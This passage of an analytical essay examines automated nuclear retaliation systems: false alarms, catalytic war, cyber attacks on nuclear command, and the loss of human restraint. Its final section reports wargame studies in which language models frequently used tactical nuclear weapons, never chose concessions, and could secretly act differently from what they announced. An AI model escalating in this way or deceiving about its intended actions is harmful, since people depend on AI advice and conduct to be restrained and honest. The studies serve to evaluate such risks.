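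The obvious reply is to arm the system only in crises, as Lowther and McGiffin propose. This helps if attacks are concentrated in crises and false signals are not. Suppose the system is armed for 10 crisis days a year, and half of the year's risk of attack falls on those days. The table again uses the two sensors with the shared fault, and varies how much more often the fault occurs on a crisis day than on a quiet day.

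| Frequency of the shared fault in a crisis | Chance of a mistaken launch in the 10 days | Chance that a joint alarm is real | Share of crisis attacks the machine must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on a quiet day | 0.001% | 95% | 5% |
| 10 times as high | 0.01% | 64% | 55% |
| 100 times as high | 0.1% | 15% | More than all of them |

Switching the machine on only in a crisis answers the objection very well in the first row, but in the last row the machine is not worth having at all. Which case applies depends on how much more likely false signals become when forces are on alert.

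The Cuban missile crisis suggests that the increase can be large. On 28 October 1962, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile about to land near Tampa, Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Other radars that should have checked the report were not working, and the office that normally warned the operators about satellites had been given other duties because of the crisis. Later that day, operators at a radar in Laredo, Texas, that had just begun operating mistook another satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD trusted the report more because it thought the report came from Moorestown, not from a new station.

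The crisis itself helped cause these errors by bringing unfinished equipment into use and taking people away from routine checks. Phillips connects eleven of his roughly twenty incidents between 1956 and 1980 with the crisis. That share exaggerates the difference between the crisis and ordinary periods, because historians have studied those weeks unusually closely and not all eleven incidents were false warnings. It still makes the first row of the table look optimistic.

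False alarms can also reinforce one another across borders. If one side responds to a false warning by putting its forces on higher alert, the other might detect this and do the same, which would seem to confirm the original warning. Paul Bracken, a political scientist quoted by the Council for a Livable World, described the American and Soviet warning systems as so tightly connected that "a perturbation in one part can be amplified throughout the entire system". A machine that treated enemy preparations as independent evidence of an attack could be responding to the effects of its own side's false alarm.

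The best evidence that both alarms of 28 October were false came when the predicted time of impact had passed and nothing had exploded. A machine that required nuclear explosions before launching would not have launched on either alarm, but one designed to launch before the first warhead landed might have, because it would have had to act before that evidence was available.

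## Third parties and adversaries who could exploit the system

The rising moon, the overheated motor and the test tape all caused alarms by accident, but someone who understood an automated system could try to produce the same signals on purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that hostile states or groups might hack such a system to start a nuclear war between their enemies, or to weaken a country's ability to retaliate. The first attack would have to trigger a launch and the second would have to prevent one, so designers who guard against either danger can easily make the other worse.

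### Catalytic war

A catalytic war is a war between two states that a third party deliberately sets off. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst brings about a reaction without being changed itself. Around 1960, strategists considered catalytic war part of the Nth country problem, the question of what would happen as more countries acquired nuclear weapons. In *Some Problems in the Near Future*, Kahn (1962) asked how a nation should react if submarine-launched missiles destroyed two of its cities and it could not tell whose submarines they were. He thought an obvious suspect might make things worse, because a third country could then attack with less fear of blame.

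The physicist Donald Kobe developed the idea of catalytic war in *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962). According to *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021), Kobe envisaged an attack that the victim blames on the wrong state, followed by a chain of retaliation and counter-retaliation. A minor nuclear power might hope that the superpowers would ruin each other, leaving it fairly unharmed and able to influence how the war ended. Critics found this far-fetched because a small state could expect to be wiped out if its plot were discovered. The risk was probably small to begin with, and better warning systems and communication between Washington and Moscow later reduced it.

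Johnson thinks the idea should be reconsidered because terrorists may not fear destruction and may no longer need a nuclear weapon. He widens the definition to include a faked attack, such as a false alert, that leads a state to strike first. He cites a 2009 study for an international disarmament commission, which warned that terrorists might find it easier to break into a command system than to build or buy a nuclear weapon. He also describes a "double-sided" attack, in which a third party strikes both rivals and each blames the other.

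Johnson supports these possibilities mainly with fictional scenarios and gives no estimate of how likely they are. His best real example is from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that his country was a nuclear power too, and Israel's defence ministry said the story was fictitious. The false report provoked an angry message from a minister, which is far less serious than a launch.

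A catalytic war, in which a third party wants two other states to fight and has to stay hidden, differs from the "catalytic posture" that the political scientist Vipin Narang describes in *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014). A weak state with this posture threatens to reveal or use its nuclear weapons so that a powerful patron, usually the United States, will help it in a crisis. The patron has to know which state is asking for help.

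### What a third party would need

To start a catalytic war, a third party would need a motive, a way to trigger it, and a victim that blames the wrong state. Automated retaliation affects each of these differently.

Suppose the plotter would gain V from the war and lose D if the victim or its allies discovered the plot. If q is the chance that the war starts and r the chance of discovery, the attempt is worth making only when

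**qV > rD.**

Suppose a plotter would lose ten times as much from being discovered as it would gain from a successful trick. If the trick had a 5 percent chance of fooling human leaders, it would be worth trying only if the chance of discovery were below 0.5 percent. If it had a 90 percent chance of setting off an automated system, the chance of discovery would only need to be below 9 percent. Automation makes the plot much more tempting, but a government would still have to be more than 91 percent sure that it would not be discovered. A group with nothing to lose would already have reason to try the trick against human leaders, but automation would make it more likely to succeed.

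A plotter trying to fool a president has to convince advisers who can ask why the supposed enemy would attack now, and who can telephone that enemy, whereas setting off a machine only requires reproducing the inputs it responds to. But rumours and faked videos, which feature heavily in Johnson's scenarios, would not directly affect a machine that responds to explosions. They could still help create the crisis in which a president switches the machine on.

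Automation has its largest effect on misattribution. If Perimeter's missiles were already aimed mostly at American targets, as Soviet and Russian accounts suggest, its designers had in effect decided years earlier to blame the United States for any explosion, and a third party would not have to plant false evidence. A system that tracks incoming missiles is harder to mislead because it can trace a land-based missile to its origin, but it could not tell who fired a missile from an unidentified submarine, as in Kahn's example.

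### One explosion in the capital

The hardest test for an automated retaliation system is a single nuclear explosion of unknown origin that destroys the capital, kills the leaders and cuts communications. The bomb might have arrived in a lorry or a ship. The main enemy, another state or a terrorist group might have set it off, or one of the country's own weapons might have exploded by accident.

| System | Response to a hidden bomb in the capital |
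|---|---|
| Fully automatic, set off by an explosion and loss of contact | Launches at its stored targets |
| Perimeter, as most accounts describe it | If already armed, passes the decision to the duty crew |
| American automatic mode, set off by incoming weapons | Does not launch, because nothing flew in |
| A machine that requires five explosions | Does not launch |
| British submarine with a letter of last resort | The captain spends days finding out what has happened |

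In Schwartz and Horowitz's account of Perimeter, a single explosion could be enough to pass the decision to the officers in the bunker. They would have been under great pressure, but they could have asked why the United States would destroy Moscow and leave every missile field untouched.

What happens after a first nuclear explosion is often the best evidence of who caused it. Suppose that in a crisis an explosion is ten times as likely to come from the main enemy as from a third party. When the first bomb goes off, the chance that the enemy is responsible is about 91 percent. Suppose also that an enemy attack would stop at one explosion for a whole hour only 2 percent of the time, while a third party's attack would do so 90 percent of the time. If an hour passes without a second explosion, the chance that the enemy is responsible falls to about 18 percent. These figures are invented, but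 a machine that fires within minutes would always act before this kind of evidence was available.

Waiting longer would help more, since scientists can analyse debris from the explosion to find out where the nuclear material came from. The analysis takes days or weeks, and may identify the state that made the material without showing who stole or bought it.

### What the main adversary could do

Unlike a third party, the main adversary would be the target of the missiles, so it would hardly want to provoke a full launch. But it might cause a series of near-activations so that the owner would lose confidence in the system and either switch it off or make the trigger harder to satisfy. Kahn described another use of provocation, in which a large power stages or counterfeits a small power's missile launch as an excuse to disarm the small power by force. A small power with an automated system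 would have more trouble denying such a launch, because its own leaders might not be sure what the system had done.

The more obvious danger is that an attacker could disable the machine before striking. The harm would be greatest if the owner depended on it. In the earlier example, the chance of retaliation was 36 percent with human command alone. Suppose the state installs a machine and neglects everything else, so that without the machine an order would go out only 10 percent of the time instead of 40. An attacker who was 95 percent confident of disabling the machine would then put the chance of retaliation at about 13 percent. If the state had kept its human command in good order, the figure would be about 39 percent. Adding a machine to working human command therefore does little harm in this case, but replacing that command with a machine could leave the country less able to deter an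 attack than before.

An adversary that knew the system's threshold could also attack just below it. If the system required five nuclear explosions to launch, four would not trigger it. If any nuclear explosion would trigger it, the adversary could try to kill the leadership with conventional weapons. Either attack would be risky against a state with several lines of command, because surviving leaders or commanders might still retaliate. It would be more promising against a state that relies entirely on the machine to retaliate once its leaders are dead.

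### Wargames with a cyber weapon

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) provides the best evidence on how people might behave if they could disable nuclear command. It reports a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, run at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a region. In the first scenario, the neighbour incited an uprising and sent in security forces. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

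The teams differed only in their cyber position. Some had an exploit that gave them access to the enemy's NC3 and would probably stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the enemy had the same kind of access to their own NC3. Others were in both situations or neither.

| Result | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | No exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
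| Used the exploit, first scenario | 45% | About half as many | – |
| Used the exploit, second scenario | 82% | 92% | Over 30% wrote one into their plans anyway |
| Used nuclear weapons, first scenario | None | None | None |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | None |

In the second scenario, 9 percent of all teams used nuclear weapons. Fear of being hacked did not push teams into striking first, contrary to what many scholars had predicted. Players whose own command was vulnerable often said the vulnerability made them more cautious. The confidence of having an exploit seems to have been more dangerous. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to disable or destroy the enemy's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans relied on the cyber weapon. Nineteen of the 39 combined it with other kinds of attack.

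Schneider and colleagues connect this to the cyber commitment problem, an idea from the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay. An attacker with secret access to a network could lose it at any time, so it has a reason to use that access quickly and follow up with other forces. It also can't openly threaten to use the access, because the victim would repair the weakness. In a crisis, the victim might therefore stand firm because it trusts its machine, while the attacker might press on because it knows the machine will fail.

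The nuclear results rest on few cases. If the four groups were about the same size, 21 percent is about six teams and 11 percent about three, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The teams wrote plans without facing a live opponent, and most players had never held high office. The exploit was also designed to be powerful. Schneider and colleagues say that such an exploit is unlikely to exist unless a state has built a highly centralised NC3 with few backups. A national dead hand might be such a system, but no team was told that the enemy had one.

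Some of the vulnerable teams turned to automation or predelegation. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its forces, to show the enemy that hacking would not prevent retaliation. Another gave junior commanders authority to retaliate for a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell the enemy so. Under that rule, a third party with no nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war by hacking one side's NC3, if that side blamed the other.

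### The disclosure dilemma

A state that announces what would trigger its system tells its rivals clearly what not to do, which strengthens deterrence and makes them less likely to trigger it by accident. But third parties who want to provoke a launch also learn which signals to produce, and attackers learn how far they can go without triggering retaliation.

The state could publish the act it will punish, such as a nuclear attack on its territory, and keep secret how the machine detects that act. This would make an attack harder to fake, but an adversary would still want to know how large an attack it could launch without triggering retaliation. The state could therefore hide the number of explosions required, or have the machine pick it at random when someone switches it on, so that no spy could discover it. The table compares a published threshold of five explosions with two random thresholds,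 each drawn from a range in which every number is equally likely.

| Explosions required | Chance that one sets it off | Chance that two do | Chance that four do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A random number from one to nine | 11% | 22% | 44% |
| A random number from three to seven | 0% | 0% | 40% |

With the widest range, even a small strike is a serious risk for an attacker, but a terrorist with one bomb has a one in nine chance of starting a general war. The range from three to seven removes that danger and still makes four explosions a serious gamble. However, two explosions would not trigger retaliation, and two warheads might be enough to destroy a capital and a reserve command post.

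Everyone who designs, builds and maintains the system also has to keep its details secret for years. The worst outcome for the owner would be for an adversary to learn those details while the owner still believed they were secret.

### How far the defences go

Isolating the machine from outside networks would stop many remote intruders, including most groups without government backing. But people would still have to build, repair and update it, and its sensors would still have to take in information from outside. Isolation also would not protect against a third party that set off a real bomb.

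A nuclear network that is separate from conventional ones and depends on a few large hubs may be a more attractive target for deliberate attack. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) argues that this design lets attackers be surer of what they are hitting and how much damage they will do. She considers a separate network with many small nodes and many routes between them the most resilient, but also the least efficient and most expensive. She thinks the most dangerous attacks are those that undermine trust in data. An automated system that acts on its data without checking it would be especially exposed to them.

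Requiring many explosions before the machine retaliates is a stronger defence against catalytic war. A terrorist group would be very lucky to get one nuclear weapon, let alone ten, so only another nuclear state could meet the condition with real bombs. Steinbruner's estimates for the 1980s implied that disabling a superpower's command would take at least dozens of warheads, and an attack on that scale would still meet a threshold of ten. But a small state whose leader could die in a single strike would lose most of the protection it had built the machine to provide.

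The historical record is also somewhat reassuring. Johnson acknowledges in the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* that no catalytic nuclear war has ever happened. At least two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, but even if the yearly chance of such a war were 1 percent, there would be a 46 percent chance of going 77 years without one. The yearly chance is probably far lower, because nobody is known to have come close to starting one. But as far as anyone knows, a plotter would have had to fool people throughout that time, so the record is little help in estimating how often someone would try to fool a machine, or succeed.

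In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) doubts that there will be such a system to exploit. He argues that no government will let a machine decide on nuclear war, mainly for the political reason that leaders will not give up the most important decision of their lives. He adds that opponents could manipulate the machine's inputs, which engineers have found very hard to prevent. He may well be right about most leaders, but some of the wargame teams chose automation because they feared that hackers would cut them off from their weapons. Although these teams had far less to lose than a real government, their reasoning shows how the threat of interference could lead a state to build a system that is itself open to interference.

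## What is lost when no human can withhold retaliation

People with the authority to retaliate can hold back because they doubt that an attack is real, or refuse to retaliate even when they believe it is. They can also retaliate in a limited way and stop once the enemy is willing to stop. How much of this restraint automation removes depends mainly on what triggers the system.

| What a person could do | Machine that launches on warning | Machine that waits for explosions and loss of contact | Perimeter with its crew |
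|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt the attack | Lost | Lost, though explosions leave less to doubt | Kept, as far as the crew's orders allow |
| Refuse to answer a real attack | Lost, even if the president is alive | Lost once the leaders are dead or cut off | Kept, as far as the crew's orders allow |
| Limit the war or end it | Lost until the first response is over | Lost, though few leaders may be left to negotiate | Lost once the command rockets have flown |

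### Doubting the warning

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computers reported a missile launch from the United States, and later four more. Less than four weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov decided the warning was false. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missiles.

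Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar had picked up nothing, although this was weak evidence because the radar could not detect missiles beyond the horizon. He had also learned in training that an American first strike would be massive, and five missiles were too few. This last reason was probably his best. Suppose he had initially thought the alarm equally likely to be real or false. If only 1 in 1,000 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, the chance that this alarm was real would fall to about 0.2 percent.

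A designer could give a machine the same rule by programming it to ignore warnings of fewer than, say, 20 missiles. That would have worked in 1983, but not in November 1979, when American screens showed a large attack. Petrov's distrust of the satellites would be harder to program, because the engineers who decided how much weight the machine gives a new sensor would usually be the people who had just declared that sensor ready for use.

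Accounts differ on how much depended on Petrov. The Pentagon's Irregular Warfare Center describes human judgement that night as "the margin between a computer error and a nuclear exchange". Bruce Blair thought it was the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war, and Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, feared that the alarm might have persuaded nervous leaders to attack first. But Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had passed on the warning, his superiors and then the Soviet leaders would have had to believe it too. The leaders would probably have waited for explosions before launching, according to Podvig's recent reading of Soviet procedure. Even if General Korobushin was right that Soviet forces were ready to launch while enemy missiles were in flight, radar would have had about 14 minutes before the expected impact to show that no missiles were coming.

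Accounts of what Petrov did also differ. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, he telephoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) attributes his reprimand to a failure to follow protocol, while Petrov recalled being reprimanded for neglecting his paperwork. If he did report a malfunction, his superiors could have overruled him but did not.

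Petrov probably stopped a false alarm that someone else might have stopped later, but this does not help the case for a machine that launches on warning. If his decision was not essential, that is because other people and another kind of sensor could still have prevented a launch. A machine acting on satellite data would have removed all of those checks. A machine that waited for explosions would not have launched that night.

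### Human error as a safeguard

The political scientist Nathan Orlando makes a general argument from cases like Petrov's in the journal Survival. Hugendubel's *Survival April-May 2026* (2026), a bookseller's guide to the issue, gives his title as "Salvific User Error", or error that saves. According to RTVI, Orlando believes that doubt, fear and caution look like human imperfections but keep deterrence stable. Drawing on Schelling and another early nuclear strategist, Bernard Brodie, he stresses the value of time, communication and the ability to reassess a situation. He accepts that a dead hand offers certainty, because the strikes would go ahead even if part of the command system had failed, but he would still limit artificial intelligence to work such as analysing data and making systems more reliable.

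Petrov's decision was an "error" only in a loose sense, since he departed from procedure but reached the right answer. An officer who was merely unreliable would be much less useful. One who decided by tossing a coin would block half of all mistaken launches, but also half of all launches in response to a real attack. Even that would have done more good than harm so far, because false alarms have been fairly common and no nuclear state has ever suffered a nuclear attack. But an attacker could count on an even chance of escaping retaliation. An officer who blocked 90 percent of mistaken launches and only 20 percent of the others would be both safer and a better deterrent. Orlando's argument is therefore strongest where people can tell false alarms from real attacks, which requires time and independent information.

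No government can be sure that its rivals will honour a ban on automated launch. He concedes to the other side that he thinks this uncertainty strengthens deterrence, because an attacker who suspects that retaliation is automatic is less likely to attack. He compares this to Nixon's attempt to seem mad. If he is right, a state gets some of the benefit of an automated system without building one. But the same suspicion would give a rival more reason to fear a mistaken launch.

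### Refusing to answer a real attack

Suppose instead that the attack is real and the warheads have landed. The moral argument against retaliating starts from the idea that killing large numbers of people who have attacked nobody needs a very strong justification, normally that it protects others. Once the attack is over, retaliation would protect nobody. Most of its victims would have had no say in their government's decision, and many would be children. On this argument, surviving leaders should refuse to retaliate, however angry they are.

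The weakest step in the moral argument is the claim that retaliation would protect nobody. The enemy might have kept weapons in reserve for another attack, or might plan to occupy the country. If nobody retaliated, other governments might conclude that nuclear aggression works. These possibilities could justify some kinds of retaliation, particularly against the enemy's remaining forces, but not every kind in every case. Someone would have to find out which of them applied, so these exceptions to the moral argument are also reasons to keep a person in charge.

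Defenders of deterrence reply that it is a mistake to judge retaliation separately from the policy it belongs to. If the threat prevents attacks, it saves lives on both sides, and it can do so only if the retaliation would follow. This is a serious argument, and its force depends on numbers. Let an attack kill K people and full retaliation kill R more. Without the machine, the chance of an attack is a, and the defender would retaliate with probability h. With a machine that always retaliates, the chance of an attack falls to a′. Leaving aside mistaken launches, the machine reduces the expected number of deaths only if

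**a′/a < (K + hR)/(K + R).**

If K and R are both 50 million and h is 80 percent, the right-hand side is 0.9, so the machine has to prevent more than one attack in ten. If h is 40 percent, it has to prevent more than three in ten, because it would retaliate in many cases where humans would not have. Some people think it is worse to kill than to fail to prevent a killing. If they count each death from retaliation twice, the machine has to prevent more than about 13 percent of attacks when h is 80 percent, rather than 10 percent.

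The argument from deterrence justifies threatening retaliation, but philosophers disagree about whether it also justifies carrying out the threat. A leader who controls the launch can make the threat and leave that question open. A president who switches on an automated system has to settle it when making the threat, before anyone has attacked and while the victims are hypothetical.

San Onofre Syndrome's *Why Don’t We Take Nuclear Weapons Seriously?* describes a proposal by Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, to make the decision to launch feel as real as possible. The launch code would be in a capsule beside a volunteer's heart, and the president would have to kill the volunteer to get it, seeing one death before ordering millions. Automated retaliation would make the decision less real, since the president would not even have to give the order.

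### Who would be responsible

If a machine launched by mistake, the president could blame the engineers, who could blame the sensors or the officers who maintained them. *AI In The Line Of Fire* and other works raise this problem, often called the responsibility gap. The gap is fairly narrow for a machine that follows fixed rules, because identifiable people wrote the rules, chose the responses and switched it on. It is wider for a neural network trained on data, because even its designers may be unable to explain why it classified an event as an attack.

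SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, finds broad agreement that people should keep control of nuclear decisions, but says that states have not yet defined which actions this covers. The American memorandum of June 2026 requires military artificial intelligence to be accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). The memorandum also protects the chain of command, but the chain of command makes someone responsible only if a person in it makes the decision.

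Punishing anyone after a nuclear war may be impossible, and survivors would have more urgent concerns. Accountability matters more beforehand, because people who know they will be responsible for a decision have more reason to question the evidence.

### Limiting a war or ending it

A nuclear war might stop after only a few weapons have been used. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling argued that the power to hurt is useful for bargaining mainly while it is held back. A government has a reason to accept a ceasefire if doing so could save its cities, but the enemy can no longer threaten those cities once it has destroyed them. Surviving leaders could therefore answer a limited attack with a limited one, spare the enemy's cities and offer to stop.

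Suppose an enemy destroys five of a country's fifty largest cities and has enough weapons in reserve to destroy the rest. If a machine launches the country's entire arsenal in response, the enemy has little reason to spare the other 45. If leaders would have had a one in five chance of ending the war at that point, automating retaliation would lose the country nine more cities on average.

A president could limit the response in advance by setting the system to attack only military targets, or to fire a few missiles and then pause. But the system could not respond to an unforeseen offer, or recognise that the enemy had deliberately avoided a city. A pause would help only if someone with authority was alive to use it, and the enemy might use it to destroy the remaining missiles. Designers could also allow leaders to send a stop order, but this would bring back the doubt about retaliation that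 the system was meant to remove.

The danger is greater if both sides automate retaliation. Automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, which, as War on the Rocks recounts, wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars of market value within minutes. The exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades afterwards, but two governments could not reverse nuclear strikes launched by systems that had reacted to each other.

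In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decisions to stop using nuclear weapons, as well as to start. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discusses this promise.

Nobody knows whether leaders could limit a nuclear war, because none has tried. If they almost certainly could not, automating retaliation would give up little in this respect. The loss is also small after a successful decapitation strike, when the people who might have negotiated are dead. It is largest for a system that launches on warning, while the president is alive and able to telephone the enemy.

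### How well people decide under pressure

This assumes that people would use their chance to hold back, and use it well. *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (2018), by the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security and technology specialist Herbert Lin, gives reasons for doubt. It opens with a remark by the scientist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who would risk his life for one suffering man but could talk impersonally about the destruction of whole cities, and found himself "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million." Slovic calls this psychic numbing. As the number of victims grows, people's feelings fail to grow with it and may even weaken.

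In a survey published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked people whether they would use a nuclear weapon against Iran to save 20,000 American troops. According to Scientific American, about 56 percent approved of a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, and support only fell to about 48 percent when the strike would kill two million. About 59 percent would have supported a president's decision to strike in either case. These results make it hard to assume that people instinctively shrink from using nuclear weapons. However, the respondents were members of the public imagining a first use, so the survey does not show how a president would respond to an attack.

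Fear and haste may impair human judgement. *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* argues that biases and emotions can lower the threshold for escalation. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* also warns of automation bias in leaders under stress. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft even though, as Chatham House points out, they had human operators in the loop. NTI (2025), which works to reduce nuclear risks, reports concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient, because new technology can corrupt the information that the human relies on.

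In a July 2025 declaration quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, a group of Nobel laureates responded to human fallibility by asking nuclear states to allow more time for decisions and to require at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear force. If two people had to agree to launch, and each independently caught 60 percent of false alarms, at least one of them would catch 84 percent. But if each, again independently, were willing to answer a real attack 80 percent of the time, both would be willing only 64 percent of the time. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic warns that the deceptions of artificial intelligence and of our own minds may make nuclear war inevitable unless governments abolish the weapons.

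### The defenders' reply

Defenders of automation can also use this research. If leaders decide badly in a few frightened minutes, it may be better for them to decide calmly in peacetime, with advisers and as much time as they need. Sparing the enemy after an attack would save millions of lives, but the chance that leaders would do so could weaken deterrence by encouraging the enemy to attack.

A president who had thought calmly about possible attacks in advance would probably decide better than one who had not. But calm does not prevent psychic numbing. Respondents to Sagan and Valentino's survey were in no danger or hurry, yet nearly half approved of killing two million people. The deaths might feel even less real to a president planning for hypothetical attacks than to one at war. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) recommends training, institutional safeguards and decision-support systems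 that allow for the limits of human thinking. These measures offer much of the benefit of preparation and leave the president free to depart from the plan.

The point about the attacker's hopes is stronger, but it applies unevenly. An attacker gains very little from the defender's ability to recognise false alarms, since nuclear explosions would soon settle any doubt about a real attack. The main exception is an attacker hoping to destroy missiles in their silos while the defender hesitates. An attacker might well hope, however, that human leaders would refuse to retaliate or would limit their response. That hope would tempt few attackers into an all-out strike if a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter one. It matters more for a limited attack, which leaves most of the victim's cities intact so that its leaders still have something to lose by retaliating. Supporters of automated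 retaliation are right that a machine could deter such an attack when human leaders might not, but if deterrence failed, the machine would turn the attack into a general war.

### Language models in simulated crises

If fixed rules remove too much judgement, a designer might try to restore some by using a machine that can assess evidence and choose a proportionate response. Recent experiments with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, give some idea of how such a machine might behave.

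In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action it had changed. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

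At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes the 95 percent as threats of nuclear strikes. Payne gives the same figure for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, but his paper clearly applies it to use as well. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Level reached, as a share of the model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
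|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened strategic nuclear strikes, or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule raised a lesser nuclear action to the maximum. The models seem to have tried to avoid total war, but that limit is far higher than the one governments have kept since 1945, which is to use no nuclear weapons at all.

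Two other results concern ending a war. Eight of the actions were concessions, from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side reduced its level of force only 25 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 also used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This is worrying because people might adopt the technology when time is short, although Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with.

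The artificial setting may explain part of the aggression. The states were fictional, the games had winners, and the instructions described one leader as inclined to take risks and sometimes included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. No people played the same game, so the results do not show that the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that did compare models with people, using a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Another 2024 study, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, found that several models tended to escalate even in simpler conflicts. Orlando uses findings like these to argue that machines lack the fear that restrains people. Payne considers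 the same explanation, but adds that the human taboo on nuclear weapons may also be weaker than it looks, because no crisis has yet tested its limits.

None of these experiments tested a machine like the one Lowther and McGiffin proposed. A fixed rule launches only when its conditions are met. It makes no judgement about reputation, an approaching deadline or whether an opponent is bluffing, so its dangers come from false inputs and badly chosen conditions. The simulations are evidence about machines with discretion, and about models that advise the people who make the final decision. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that strategists already use such models for advice. Singer points out that section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for 2025 also calls for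 a human in the loop in nuclear decisions.

A designer who wants a machine to check whether retaliation is warranted, and to be able to withhold or limit it, must therefore choose between fixed rules and a model that makes its own judgements. Fixed rules are predictable, but they allow restraint only in circumstances that someone foresaw. A model might find an unforeseen reason to hold back or to fire, and its owner could not be confident beforehand which it would do.
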